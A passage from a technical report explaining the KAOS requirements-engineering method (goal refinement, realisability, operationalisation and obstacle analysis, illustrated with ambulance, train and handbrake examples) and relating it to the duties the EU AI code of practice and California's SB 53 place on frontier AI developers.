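# Goal decomposition with KAOS for AI safety governance: tracing requirements to engineering practice, and where the tree structure fails

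## Requirements, goals and the duties placed on AI developers

KAOS is a method from requirements engineering, a branch of software engineering. Before a computer system is designed, analysts use KAOS to work out what the system, together with the people and devices around it, has to achieve. They begin with a broad goal, such as safe transport on a railway, and divide it into subgoals until they can assign each one to a single person, team, device or program. They then look for conditions that could prevent each subgoal from being met. The resulting diagram, called the goal graph, links every technical requirement to the purpose behind it.

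Governments now set broad goals for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Under the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models, a developer commits to keeping severe risks from its models "acceptable". An engineer at that company who configures a training run decides which data to use, which behaviour to reward and which tests the finished model must pass. Someone has to show how these decisions help fulfil the company's duty and, when a test fails or an assumption turns out to be wrong, know which part of the duty is no longer shown to be met. Requirements engineers have worked on this kind of problem since the 1970s, and KAOS is one of their most developed methods. However, they designed it for systems whose behaviour programmers write down, while a modern AI system acquires its behaviour through training.

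### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the field its basic distinction in a 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. As Zave recalls, the two felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood better what requirements and their refinement meant. Their framework separates three kinds of statement:

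- A requirement (R) describes something that people want to be true in the world.
- A domain assumption (D) describes how the world behaves, whatever the machine does.
- A specification (S) describes what the machine does at its boundary with the world, using only things that the machine can sense or control.

D and S together must entail R, written D, S ⊨ R, which means that R holds in every situation where D and S both hold. D and S must also be consistent with each other, because contradictory statements entail any requirement. The relation is now standard teaching material. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, present it to their students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

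An automatic handbrake shows how the relation works. The example comes from van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work by the Belgian computer scientist who led the development of KAOS. The requirement is that the handbrake comes off when the engine speeds up. The controller has no direct contact with the engine or the brake. It reads one variable, motor.Regime, and sets another, handBrakeCtrl. The statements are therefore:

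- R: MotorRaising → HandbrakeReleased
- S: motor.Regime = 'up' → handBrakeCtrl = 'off'
- D: motor.Regime = 'up' ↔ MotorRaising, and handBrakeCtrl = 'off' ↔ HandbrakeReleased

The first equivalence in D states that the sensor is accurate, and the second that the brake obeys the controller. Replacing each variable in S with its real-world counterpart gives R, so the argument is valid.

R in turn serves the broader aim of releasing the brake exactly when the driver wants to set off. To get from R to that aim, the designer must also assume, among other things, that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. This assumption is false because air conditioning also raises the engine speed. On a hot day, the brake could therefore come off when the driver doesn't intend to move, even though the controller meets its specification.

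Van Lamsweerde also cites the landing of an Airbus A320 in the rain at Warsaw. The braking logic may have depended on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, but an aquaplaning plane moves without its wheels turning.

D contains three kinds of statement, which fail in different ways. Van Lamsweerde reserves the term "domain property" for statements that always hold, typically because of natural laws. A "domain hypothesis" is a description that could turn out to be false, such as the statement that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°. An "expectation" prescribes how people or devices outside the machine should behave, for instance that drivers press the accelerator when they want to start. The software cannot enforce an expectation, so an organisation that depends on one may have to write procedures for people to follow. Much of what an AI developer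 relies on consists of expectations, such as that staff will follow a review process and customers will respect the terms of use.

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, derives four checks from the same distinction. The first two are whether the program satisfies S and whether S together with D gives R. The other two are whether the analyst has found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant domain properties. Easterbrook considers the first check entirely objective, and conceivably open to automation, if one knows all the properties of the program and the computer and has written S precisely enough. These conditions are difficult to meet for an AI system.

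### Where KAOS came from

Anne Dardenne, Axel van Lamsweerde and Stephen Fickas published KAOS in 1993, in *Goal-Directed Requirements Acquisition*. Work on it had begun around 1990 at the University of Louvain in Belgium and the University of Oregon. The name first stood for "Knowledge Acquisition in automated specification" and was later read as "Keep All Objectives Satisfied". In *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, a 2001 survey of the field, van Lamsweerde writes that the AND/OR graphs of KAOS, which show how subgoals combine or offer alternatives, come directly from early AI research on problem solving.

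The early KAOS papers called Jackson's requirements "system goals" and his specifications "software constraints". Van Lamsweerde credits Jackson with showing how much the arguments depend on assumptions about the world. Later versions of KAOS apply D, S ⊨ R repeatedly. Specifications and assumptions entail a requirement, that requirement and further assumptions entail a higher one, and so on up to the top-level goal.

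KAOS also records who is responsible for what. A broad goal such as safe rail transport needs train controllers, station computers, communication equipment and passengers to cooperate. Once a subgoal is narrow enough for a single party, the analyst assigns it to that party. The subgoal becomes a requirement if the party is part of the new software, and an assumption, which the software cannot enforce, if the party is a person or an existing device.

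Van Lamsweerde takes two tests from earlier work by Yue. A specification is complete, relative to a set of goals, if one can prove every goal from the specification and the known properties of the domain. A requirement is pertinent if the proof of at least one goal uses it. Applied to an AI developer's safety measures, the completeness test would show whether the measures are enough to achieve the developer's stated goals, and the pertinence test would identify any measure that serves none of them.

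### How a learned model is made

Engineers train a learned model rather than programming it as they would a handbrake controller. They start with a large collection of data and a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program feeds the data through the function, scores the output and shifts the weights slightly to improve the score, repeating this an enormous number of times. The score is called the training signal. For a language model, the signal at first measures how well the model predicts the next fragment of text. In later stages it comes from examples of good answers, people's ratings or automatic graders. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September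 2025*, 2025).

The developer then tests the model, often retrains it in response to the results, and releases it, sometimes to a small group of users first. The rules that determine how the finished model answers a chemistry question, or whether it deletes a file, are in its weights rather than in the code engineers wrote to train it. Nobody can yet read billions of weights as a set of instructions.

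The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) requires developers to report to the regulator a "model specification" of how they want a model to behave, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. In Zave and Jackson's terms, this looks like S. But while programmers turn each clause of an ordinary specification into code, developers implement a model specification by choosing training data and a training signal, then test how much of it the model has picked up. The chapter also requires open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", which the maker of a handbrake controller would have little reason to do.

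Three ordinary words mean different things in requirements engineering and in AI research. The last column shows how this report uses each word from here on.

| Word | Meaning in requirements engineering | Meaning in AI research | Usage from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What people want a system to bring about or keep true | What an AI system pursues | "Goal" has only the requirements meaning. What a trained system in fact tends to pursue is its "learned objective". |
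| Agent | Any person, team, device or program that can take responsibility for a goal | An AI system that acts through tools such as a browser | "KAOS agent" and "AI agent" |
| Model | A description of a system, such as a diagram of its goals | A trained AI system | "Model" means the trained system. The KAOS diagram is the "goal graph". |

### The European code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category that covers only the most advanced models. The code of practice is one way for these providers to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code, the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI,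 while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Providers that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means. Under the safety and security chapter, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Each signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework that outlines how it will ensure that systemic risks from its models are acceptable. Before it places a model on the market, the signatory identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It may proceed only once it has judged the risks acceptable.

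The code contains no figure for acceptable risk, and Samwald and colleagues leave the criteria to the company, within limits. For each identified risk, the company normally defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and explains why these tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin to allow for tests that missed some of the model's abilities and for safeguards that someone might get around. The legal text therefore gives only an outline of R, which the company has to complete.

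In its report to the EU's AI Office on each model, a company must justify in detail its claim that the risks are acceptable. It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This comes close to legally requiring the company to state D, but the company chooses the form of the argument, and the measure does not oblige it to link each safeguard to the assumptions behind it.

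The code also has a counterpart to responsibility assignment in KAOS. It requires companies to allocate risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance to particular parts of the organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on this measure because it most needs clarification, and provides a detailed checklist for implementing it.

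The Act's rules on these models have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, and the rules for standalone "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category, now start in December 2027 (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

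### SB 53 and the companies' own frameworks

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first US law on frontier AI safety and a milder successor to a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. The act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

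Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation.

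SB 53 and the European code set different goals. The code obliges signatories to judge their risks acceptable before they proceed. SB 53's framework provisions require a developer to describe how it approaches each topic and then do what it has described, but they set no minimum level of safety. The law therefore enforces the company's own wording, so the duty is only as specific as the framework the company writes. The legislature said that it intended to increase transparency, and that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

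Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the definition covers only events that have already caused harm. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported in September that a hack involving OpenAI's systems fell outside the law. California's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced another bill, which CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes as an attempt to slow the technology's development and manage its risks better. New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that, like California's, centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

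Safety frameworks are older than either instrument. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Under most frameworks, if tests show that a model has reached a certain dangerous capability, the company will apply certain safeguards before going further. In 2025 the Californian legislature described frameworks as established practice among the major developers, but noted that not every company reported enough. The frameworks also vary a good deal in quality. A framework is now compulsory for large developers in California and for signatories in Europe.

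A framework sits in the middle of the chain, below the law's broad aim and above the training runs, tests and access controls that engineers manage. How far down the chain it should reach is unsettled, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. The study describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to verify what the companies claim. To verify that a safeguard serves the law's purpose, an official needs each step of the argument connecting the two, along with the assumptions behind it.

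## Formal theory: how KAOS refines a goal into requirements

KAOS replaces the single argument D, S ⊨ R with a graph of smaller arguments that an analyst can check separately. Its developers often illustrate it with ambulance dispatching. *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles* (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, 2013) starts from the goal that an ambulance reaches the scene within 14 minutes of the incident being reported. The ORCON ambulance standards set this target for 95% of cases, but the basic KAOS method requires a goal to hold always.

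### Writing a goal in temporal logic

KAOS states goals in temporal logic, which deals with how things change over time. A state gives the value of every variable in the system at one moment, such as where each ambulance is and whether it is free. A history is a sequence of states. Each goal separates the histories that satisfy it from those that violate it, and a system meets the goal if all its possible histories satisfy it. The notation needs only a few operators:

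- ○P: P holds in the next state.
- ◊P: P holds now or at some later time. ◊≤d P sets a deadline, d.
- □P: P holds now and at all later times.
- P W N: P holds until N becomes true, and for ever if N never does.
- P ⇒ Q: whenever P holds, Q holds. It is short for □(P → Q).

The ambulance goal is therefore:

IncidentReported ⇒ ◊≤14min AmbulanceOnScene

Most goals follow one of four patterns that van Lamsweerde and Letier define in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*. In their definitions, C is the current condition, T is the target, and N is a new condition that ends the obligation.

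| Pattern | In words | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve | If C, then sooner or later T | C ⇒ ◊T | A reported incident leads to an ambulance on the scene |
| Cease | If C, then sooner or later not T | C ⇒ ◊¬T | Once the incident is over, the ambulance stops being on call for it |
| Maintain | If C, then T, always or until N | C ⇒ T, or C ⇒ T W N | A mobilised ambulance stays mobilised until it reaches the scene |
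| Avoid | If C, then not T, always or until N | C ⇒ ¬T, or C ⇒ ¬T W N | Sensitive information never leaks |

Achieve and Cease goals require a system to do something, while Maintain and Avoid goals limit what it does. A dispatching system that never sent anyone would satisfy many Avoid goals, but it would violate the 14-minute goal at the first emergency.

Analysts can use the pattern names without writing any formulas. Van Lamsweerde's *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* describes the method as having "two buttons". The default is a diagram with definitions in ordinary language, and analysts use formal logic only for the parts critical enough to justify the work.

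All four patterns describe behavioural goals, which a given history either satisfies or violates. Soft goals are met only to a degree. Van Lamsweerde's *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options* gives the example of reducing a meeting organiser's workload. One scheduling system may reduce it more than another, but no history satisfies the goal outright. Analysts therefore derive operations from behavioural goals and use soft goals to choose between designs. This distinction differs from the more familiar one between functions and qualities. Confidentiality, for example, is a quality but also a behavioural goal, because an observer can tell whether a secret has leaked.

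### AND-refinement and OR-refinement

An AND-refinement replaces a goal with a set of subgoals that together suffice for it. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde divide the 14 minutes into one minute to choose an ambulance and 13 minutes for it to arrive:

- IncidentReported ⇒ ◊≤1min AmbulanceAllocated
- AmbulanceAllocated ⇒ ◊≤13min AmbulanceOnScene

The next refinement divides the 13 minutes at the moment the crew sets off. A mobilised ambulance has 11 minutes to reach the scene, which leaves two minutes for mobilisation. Mobilisation splits into two cases, because the chosen ambulance may be on the road or at its station.

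An OR-refinement records alternative sets of subgoals, any one of which is enough to achieve the parent goal. Van Lamsweerde's meeting scheduler has to find out when the participants are free. It can ask them by email, read their electronic diaries or assume a default such as working days. Each alternative can have an AND-refinement. The email option works only if the scheduler sends the requests, the participants answer and the communication system delivers the messages. Soft goals help the analyst choose between the alternatives. Email gives more accurate answers, because people know their own plans, but some people are slow to reply. Reading diaries is quicker and disturbs nobody, but the diaries may be out of date.

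### Three tests of an AND-refinement

Let G be the parent goal, SG1 to SGn its subgoals, and Dom the known domain properties. A correct AND-refinement passes three tests:

- Complete: {SG1, ..., SGn, Dom} ⊨ G. The subgoals and the domain properties guarantee the parent.
- Consistent: {SG1, ..., SGn, Dom} ⊭ false. The subgoals do not contradict one another or the domain properties.
- Minimal: for every i, {all subgoals except SGi, Dom} ⊭ G. The parent no longer follows if any one subgoal is missing.

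An incomplete refinement can look convincing. In *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, van Lamsweerde considers the goal that a train on one block of track eventually reaches the next block. An analyst proposes two subgoals: the signal eventually changes to "go", and a train on its block with the signal at "go" eventually moves to the next block. The checking tool FAUST found a sequence of events that satisfies both subgoals but violates the parent goal, because the train goes back to the previous block before the signal changes. The refinement needs a third subgoal, that the train waits on its block until it moves to the next one.

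For an inconsistent refinement, suppose that an analyst adds a rule to the ambulance example under which crews must finish 15 minutes of paperwork after every allocation before they reach a scene:

AmbulanceAllocated ⇒ □≤15min ¬AmbulanceOnScene

No ambulance can obey this rule and also arrive within 13 minutes of its allocation. The two requirements logically contradict each other only if Dom states that people report incidents, because a history without emergencies satisfies every rule about emergencies. Without this consistency test, contradictory subgoals would automatically pass the completeness test.

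The published ambulance graph contains a refinement that isn't minimal. The mobilisation goal at the bottom has two subgoals, one for a fax and one for a phone call, along with a domain property that either message is enough to mobilise the ambulance. An analyst could therefore remove either subgoal and still derive the parent. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde describe the graph's other three refinements as complete, consistent and minimal, but this one only as complete and consistent. A safety engineer might well want both channels in case one fails. Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, requires refinements to be complete and consistent but only "ideally" minimal, which allows such backups.

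### Refinement patterns

Proving every refinement from scratch would take an expert and a theorem prover. Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996), in *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*, introduced a catalogue of ready-made refinements instead. Someone proves each pattern once, and an analyst who fills in its variables gets a correct refinement without repeating the proof. Three common patterns for reaching a target T from a condition C are:

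- Milestone: C ⇒ ◊M and M ⇒ ◊T. The system reaches T by way of an intermediate condition M. With deadlines, the two periods add up, as with the one minute and the 13 minutes.
- Case: (C ∧ Case1) ⇒ ◊T and (C ∧ Case2) ⇒ ◊T, together with a domain property that one of the two cases always applies. The split between ambulances on the road and at the station follows this pattern.
- Guard introduction: C ⇒ ◊D, (C ∧ D) ⇒ ◊T and C ⇒ C W T. The system can move to T only once a guard D holds, as when a train needs a "go" signal.

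The proof of the guard pattern shows why the train example needs its third subgoal. D becomes true at some point after C. By then, either T has already become true and the parent goal is satisfied, or C still holds, because it can end only when T becomes true. If C still holds, C and D are true together, and T follows. Without C ⇒ C W T, C could stop holding before D became true, and the other two subgoals would not guarantee T. An analyst who had written only the first two subgoals could find the missing one by comparing them with the pattern.

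FAUST translates the subgoals, the domain properties and the negation of the parent goal into a form that a standard solver can search for a history that satisfies all three. Any such history is a counterexample, and it often helps the user see what is missing. However, the user limits the length of the histories and the number of objects, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the refinement is complete. A pattern does provide a proof, though that proof depends on the domain properties being true.

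Practical experience with the patterns comes mainly from their developers. In *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals*, Letier and van Lamsweerde report that they had used refinement patterns in more than 15 industrial projects by a consulting company and found the patterns very helpful for completing refinements.

Analysts build the graph by asking HOW and WHY questions. Asking HOW an ambulance can arrive within 14 minutes leads down to allocation and mobilisation. Asking WHY a member of staff fills in an incident form leads up to the allocation decision and then to the 14 minutes. The method therefore works in both directions, though van Lamsweerde's 2001 survey notes a common misunderstanding that it works only from the top down. Analysts also find goals by listing the faults of an existing system and negating them, and by searching documents and interview transcripts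 for words that express a purpose. They stop asking HOW when a single KAOS agent can be responsible for each subgoal, and stop asking WHY at the boundary of the system, where any broader goal would need the help of outside parties.

### When a KAOS agent can take on a goal

A leaf goal becomes a requirement if it is assigned to the new software, or an expectation if it is assigned to someone else, such as an ambulance crew. This choice often stays open for some time. For instance, either the pilot or the autopilot could be responsible for reverse thrust on landing, and each choice produces a different system. One rule of thumb in van Lamsweerde's survey is to avoid assigning a goal to a KAOS agent whose wishes conflict with it. Analysts can also list everything assigned to one person, as van Lamsweerde does for an overloaded air traffic controller.

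An assignment is of little use if the KAOS agent lacks the means to carry it out. Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, a 2002 paper, made this condition precise. Every KAOS agent monitors some variables and controls others. Its behaviour is a transition system, which fixes the starting values of the variables it controls and then the next values it may give them, depending on everything it has monitored and controlled so far. A KAOS agent, ag, can realise a goal G if some transition system over its own variables satisfies:

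RUN(ag) = HIST(G)

RUN(ag) is the set of histories that the transition system can produce, and HIST(G) is the set that the goal allows. Requiring the two sets to be equal excludes solutions that are stricter than the goal. Letier and van Lamsweerde use the example of a controller that should switch on a mine's pump when the water is high but cannot monitor the water level. It could satisfy the goal by leaving the pump on permanently, but it would not realise the goal, because the goal also allows many histories in which the pump is off.

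Realisability concerns only what a KAOS agent could do. Once the agent is responsible for a goal G, its actual behaviour must also stay within the histories that G allows, so RUN(ag) ⊆ HIST(G). Engineers can check this against the transition system of a programmed controller, but nobody writes a transition system for a learned model.

Letier and van Lamsweerde prove that a KAOS agent is unable to realise a goal if and only if at least one of five conditions applies:

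- Lack of monitorability. The goal depends on something the KAOS agent cannot observe.
- Lack of controllability. The goal constrains something the KAOS agent cannot change.
- Reference to the future. A gate controller cannot open a railway crossing whenever no train will pass in the next few minutes, unless something tells it what is coming.
- External unachievability. Circumstances outside the KAOS agent's control can make the goal impossible.
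- Unbounded achievement. The goal has no deadline, so the KAOS agent could put it off for ever without violating it at any particular moment.

Their version of the ambulance goal is that, for every urgent call, an available ambulance within 11 minutes of the incident sets off in less than three minutes. The dispatching software cannot realise it for three separate reasons. It can't observe the incident or the ambulances, it can't drive an ambulance, and there may be no free ambulance nearby. Each problem has its own refinement tactic:

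1. To tell the software where the incident is, they introduce an incident form. A control assistant has to fill it in within a set time and record the location accurately.
2. The software cannot mobilise an ambulance, but it can issue an allocation order. The order becomes a milestone, and the ambulance staff are responsible for setting off once they receive it.
3. To deal with a shortage of ambulances, they add a goal that every location always has a free ambulance within 11 minutes. The software's own goal then makes an exception for times when there is none.
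4. To tell the software where the ambulances are, they introduce a record for each one, along with a goal that its status and location are accurate.

The software's responsibility is now much narrower. When it receives an incident form, it must allocate an ambulance that the records show is nearby and available.

Steps 1 and 4 use the unmonitorability pattern, which replaces a variable that the KAOS agent cannot observe with an image of it that the agent can observe, and adds an accuracy goal that the two always match. Step 2 handles lack of controllability with a milestone. Another tactic for uncontrollability gives the KAOS agent control of a signal and adds a separate goal, analogous to the accuracy goal, that the signal has the intended effect, for example that a pump starts whenever its switch is on.

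These tactics make the software's task feasible by making other parties responsible for keeping certain statements true. If the control assistant types in the wrong street, the software can meet its requirement and still send the ambulance to the wrong place. For a landing plane, the same tactic produces the assumption about turning wheels, which is false when the plane aquaplanes. KAOS analyzes such obstacles separately, but the refinement already identifies the assumption and the party responsible for it.

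### From leaf goals to operations

A leaf goal states what must be true, and a programmer also needs to know what the software should do and when. Operationalisation translates the goal into conditions on operations, each of which changes the state in a single step. Every operation has a domain precondition and a domain postcondition, DomPre and DomPost, which describe what the operation is. Opening a train's doors, for example, takes them from closed to open. The analyst then adds required conditions, R, for the sake of particular goals. With op standing for DomPre ∧ ○DomPost, the change that the operation makes, they are:

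| Required condition | Effect | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Permission: the operation may happen only when R holds | op ⇒ R |
| Trigger condition | Obligation: the operation must happen when R and DomPre hold | (R ∧ DomPre) ⇒ op |
| Postcondition | Result: R holds after every use of the operation | op ⇒ ○R |

This step has patterns too. For a goal of the form C ⇒ ◊≤d T, Letier and van Lamsweerde define an operation that makes T true, with a trigger at the last possible moment. Suppose the dispatching software has 60 seconds to allocate an ambulance after it receives the incident form, and the system counts time in seconds. The software may allocate one earlier, but it must do so when the trigger becomes true, after 59 seconds without an allocation.

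Analysts often leave out a condition when they rely on intuition. In the mine example, the controller's leaf goal is that the pump switch is on in the next state whenever the high-water flag is on. The obvious condition is a trigger that obliges the controller to switch the pump on when the flag is on. The operation for switching the pump off also needs the precondition that the flag is off, because otherwise the controller could switch the pump off while the flag is still on.

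A correct operationalisation passes the three earlier tests, with two differences. The required conditions must guarantee the goal without domain properties, because the responsible KAOS agent cannot rely on those properties. Minimality also requires the goal to entail the conditions, so that they demand no more than the goal does.

An operation that serves several goals must satisfy a further rule: whenever a trigger obliges the KAOS agent to act, every precondition must permit it. In symbols, (ReqTrig ∧ DomPre) ⇒ ReqPre. Van Lamsweerde's specification for opening train doors shows how this can go wrong. It has three required conditions, each labelled with its goal:

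- For keeping the doors closed while the train moves, the measured speed must be zero.
- For safe entry and exit, the train must be at a platform.
- For avoiding delay to passengers, the doors must open when the train has just stopped.

If a train halts in a tunnel, the last condition requires the controller to open the doors, but the platform condition forbids it. The specification satisfies the rule only if trains never stop between platforms. Letier and van Lamsweerde advise analysts to resolve such conflicts in the goals instead of patching the operations. Here, analysts could restrict the goal of avoiding delay to stops at platforms.

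### Tracing, completeness and change

The labels on the door conditions are traceability links. Other links connect each leaf goal to the KAOS agent responsible for it and to the objects it mentions. An engineer who wants to remove the platform condition can see that it protects passengers getting on and off, then follow the graph upwards to find the broader goals that depend on it. Some checks need no logic, such as listing every operation that serves no leaf goal, which a tool can do.

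The links also allow analysts to apply Yue's tests of completeness and pertinence to the whole graph. With REQ for the requirements and EXPECT for the expectations, completeness means that, for every goal G that the analysts have identified:

{REQ, EXPECT, Dom} ⊢ G

The symbol ⊢ means that G can be proved from the statements on the left, and a requirement is pertinent if it is used in at least one such proof. Van Lamsweerde notes that completeness and pertinence are both relative to the goals, expectations and domain properties that the analysts know about. An inadequate set of requirements can therefore appear complete because nobody thought of a goal it fails to meet, or because the proof relies on a false domain property.

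Van Lamsweerde's 2001 survey also claims that goal graphs help engineers manage change: "The higher level a goal is, the more stable it will be." A requirement is one way of achieving a goal, so people are more likely to replace the requirement than to abandon the goal. For example, an ambulance service might replace its faxes with phone calls but keep its 14-minute target. The survey notes that successive versions of a system often share their high-level goals, and that another researcher had made the same observation. The stability claim is a generalisation from experience and does not follow from the logic. The 2002 papers with Letier say more cautiously that a higher-level goal is "likely" to be more stable.

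Van Lamsweerde and Letier define the result as an AND/OR directed acyclic graph, in which a subgoal may have several parents, although people often draw it as a tree. For instance, accurate records of where ambulances are could support both the choice of an ambulance for an incident and the goal of keeping one within 11 minutes of every location. Sharing a subgoal does not invalidate either refinement, because the analyst tests each parent against its own set of subgoals. If the records become unreliable, the analyst can follow the links to both parents. KAOS can therefore represent a safety measure that serves several purposes. The definition excludes cycles, so a goal cannot depend on itself through a chain of its own subgoals.

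## Formal theory: obstacles, conflicts and the probability that a goal is met

A correct refinement guarantees the parent goal only when every subgoal holds. One leaf goal in the ambulance graph is that a mobilised ambulance reaches the scene within 11 minutes. Because a KAOS goal applies to every possible history, a single ambulance delayed by roadworks violates it. Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe such first-draft goals as too ideal, and find them in many other systems. For a scientific journal, reviewers are assumed to return their reports within four weeks, and for a meeting scheduler, everybody is assumed to read their email. Software that depends on such assumptions includes no response for when they are false.

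Van Lamsweerde and Letier look for exceptions while the goals are still open to change, because analysts can then choose different subgoals or give a task to another KAOS agent. Programmers can add error handling later, but by then someone has usually decided what the software will do and what people will do.

### Deriving an obstacle from a goal

An obstacle O to a goal G is a condition that passes two tests:

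- Obstruction: {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G. If O occurs, G fails.
- Domain consistency: {O, Dom} ⊭ false. The known domain properties allow O to occur.

The second test excludes situations that can't occur. Suppose an alarm must sound whenever a device is running and its pressure is too low. If the alarm stayed silent at low pressure while the device was both running and starting up, that would violate the goal, but it isn't an obstacle if the device can't be in both modes at once.

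In the ambulance example, the arrival goal is AmbulanceMobilized ⇒ ◊≤11min AmbulanceOnScene. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde derive an obstacle to it in three steps:

1. Negate the goal. The result is ◊(AmbulanceMobilized ∧ □≤11min ¬AmbulanceOnScene), which means that at some point a mobilised ambulance fails to reach the scene for 11 minutes.
2. Ask what the target requires. An ambulance at the scene is not in a traffic jam, so AmbulanceOnScene ⇒ ¬AmbulanceInTrafficJam. It follows that an ambulance in a traffic jam is not at the scene.
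3. In the negated goal, replace ¬AmbulanceOnScene with the condition that implies it. This gives the obstacle ◊(AmbulanceMobilized ∧ □≤11min AmbulanceInTrafficJam).

The procedure is called regression, and the analyst can repeat it with other domain properties to find other obstacles. The analyst can start without a full list of these properties and find more by asking ambulance crews what has to be true for them to arrive.

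The formula in step 3 is narrower than the everyday idea of being stuck in traffic. It covers only an ambulance that spends the full 11 minutes in a jam, although five minutes might be enough to make it late. A looser condition would include the shorter delay, but it would obstruct the goal only some of the time, and the basic definition does not allow that.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier also provide already proved patterns, as KAOS does for refinements. One pattern applies when a condition has to persist until the target is reached. For example, an ambulance must remain mobilised for an incident until it arrives, so one obstacle is that somebody cancels or redirects it on the way. For less formal work they offer checklists. If a KAOS agent relies on information, the analyst asks whether that information could be missing, late or wrong, and whether the agent could confuse it with information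 about something else. The checklists are easier to use than the formal techniques but less accurate, and they don't guarantee a complete set of obstacles.

### Obstacle trees and completeness

Analysts arrange the obstacles to a leaf goal in a tree, with the negated goal at the root. A mobilised ambulance can be late because it is stuck in traffic, lost or broken down, and these three causes form an OR-refinement. An ambulance gets lost when it is in an unfamiliar area and its satellite navigation isn't working, and these two conditions form an AND-refinement. The tree resembles a safety engineer's fault tree, except that its root is the failure of a stated goal and each link is a logical claim that analysts can check.

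The designer can pick one alternative from a goal's OR-refinement and ignore the rest, but has to consider every alternative cause in an obstacle's OR-refinement, because any of them can defeat the goal.

A set of obstacles is complete if the goal holds whenever none of them occurs:

{¬O1, ..., ¬On, Dom} ⊨ G

The landing plane example shows how much this depends on Dom. The assumption is that a plane moving on the runway has its wheels turning. Van Lamsweerde and Letier start from three domain properties: the wheels turn only if they are out, only if they are not blocked, and only if the plane is not aquaplaning. Regression then produces three obstacles. To prove that this set is complete, the analyst needs a fourth property, that these three necessary conditions are together sufficient for a moving plane's wheels to turn.

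The fourth property is the hardest to justify, because it rules out any cause nobody has thought of. An analyst can always make a set formally complete by adding one more obstacle, namely that the goal fails although none of the listed obstacles has occurred. Van Lamsweerde and Letier include this step in their procedure. If the extra obstacle contradicts the domain properties, the original set was already complete; otherwise, the analyst looks for specific causes behind it.

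They applied the method to the London Ambulance Service's dispatching system, which failed in October 1992 and again in November. They reconstructed the goal graph from the inquiry report, derived obstacles to each leaf goal and compared these with what had gone wrong. The obstacles covered the problems that had occurred and many others that could have. However, they already knew how the system had failed, and their main source was the report on those failures. The case is therefore better evidence that the method can organise known problems than that it can predict new ones.

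### Resolving an obstacle

Van Lamsweerde and Letier attribute many of the reported failures in London to poor handling of one obstacle, in which a crew takes a mobilisation order intended for another ambulance. Several of their tactics apply to it, and other obstacles illustrate the rest:

- Substitute the goal. Orders no longer name a particular ambulance, and the crews at the station decide which one to send.
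- Change the responsible KAOS agent. If a busy person never answers the meeting scheduler's requests, their secretary can provide the dates instead.
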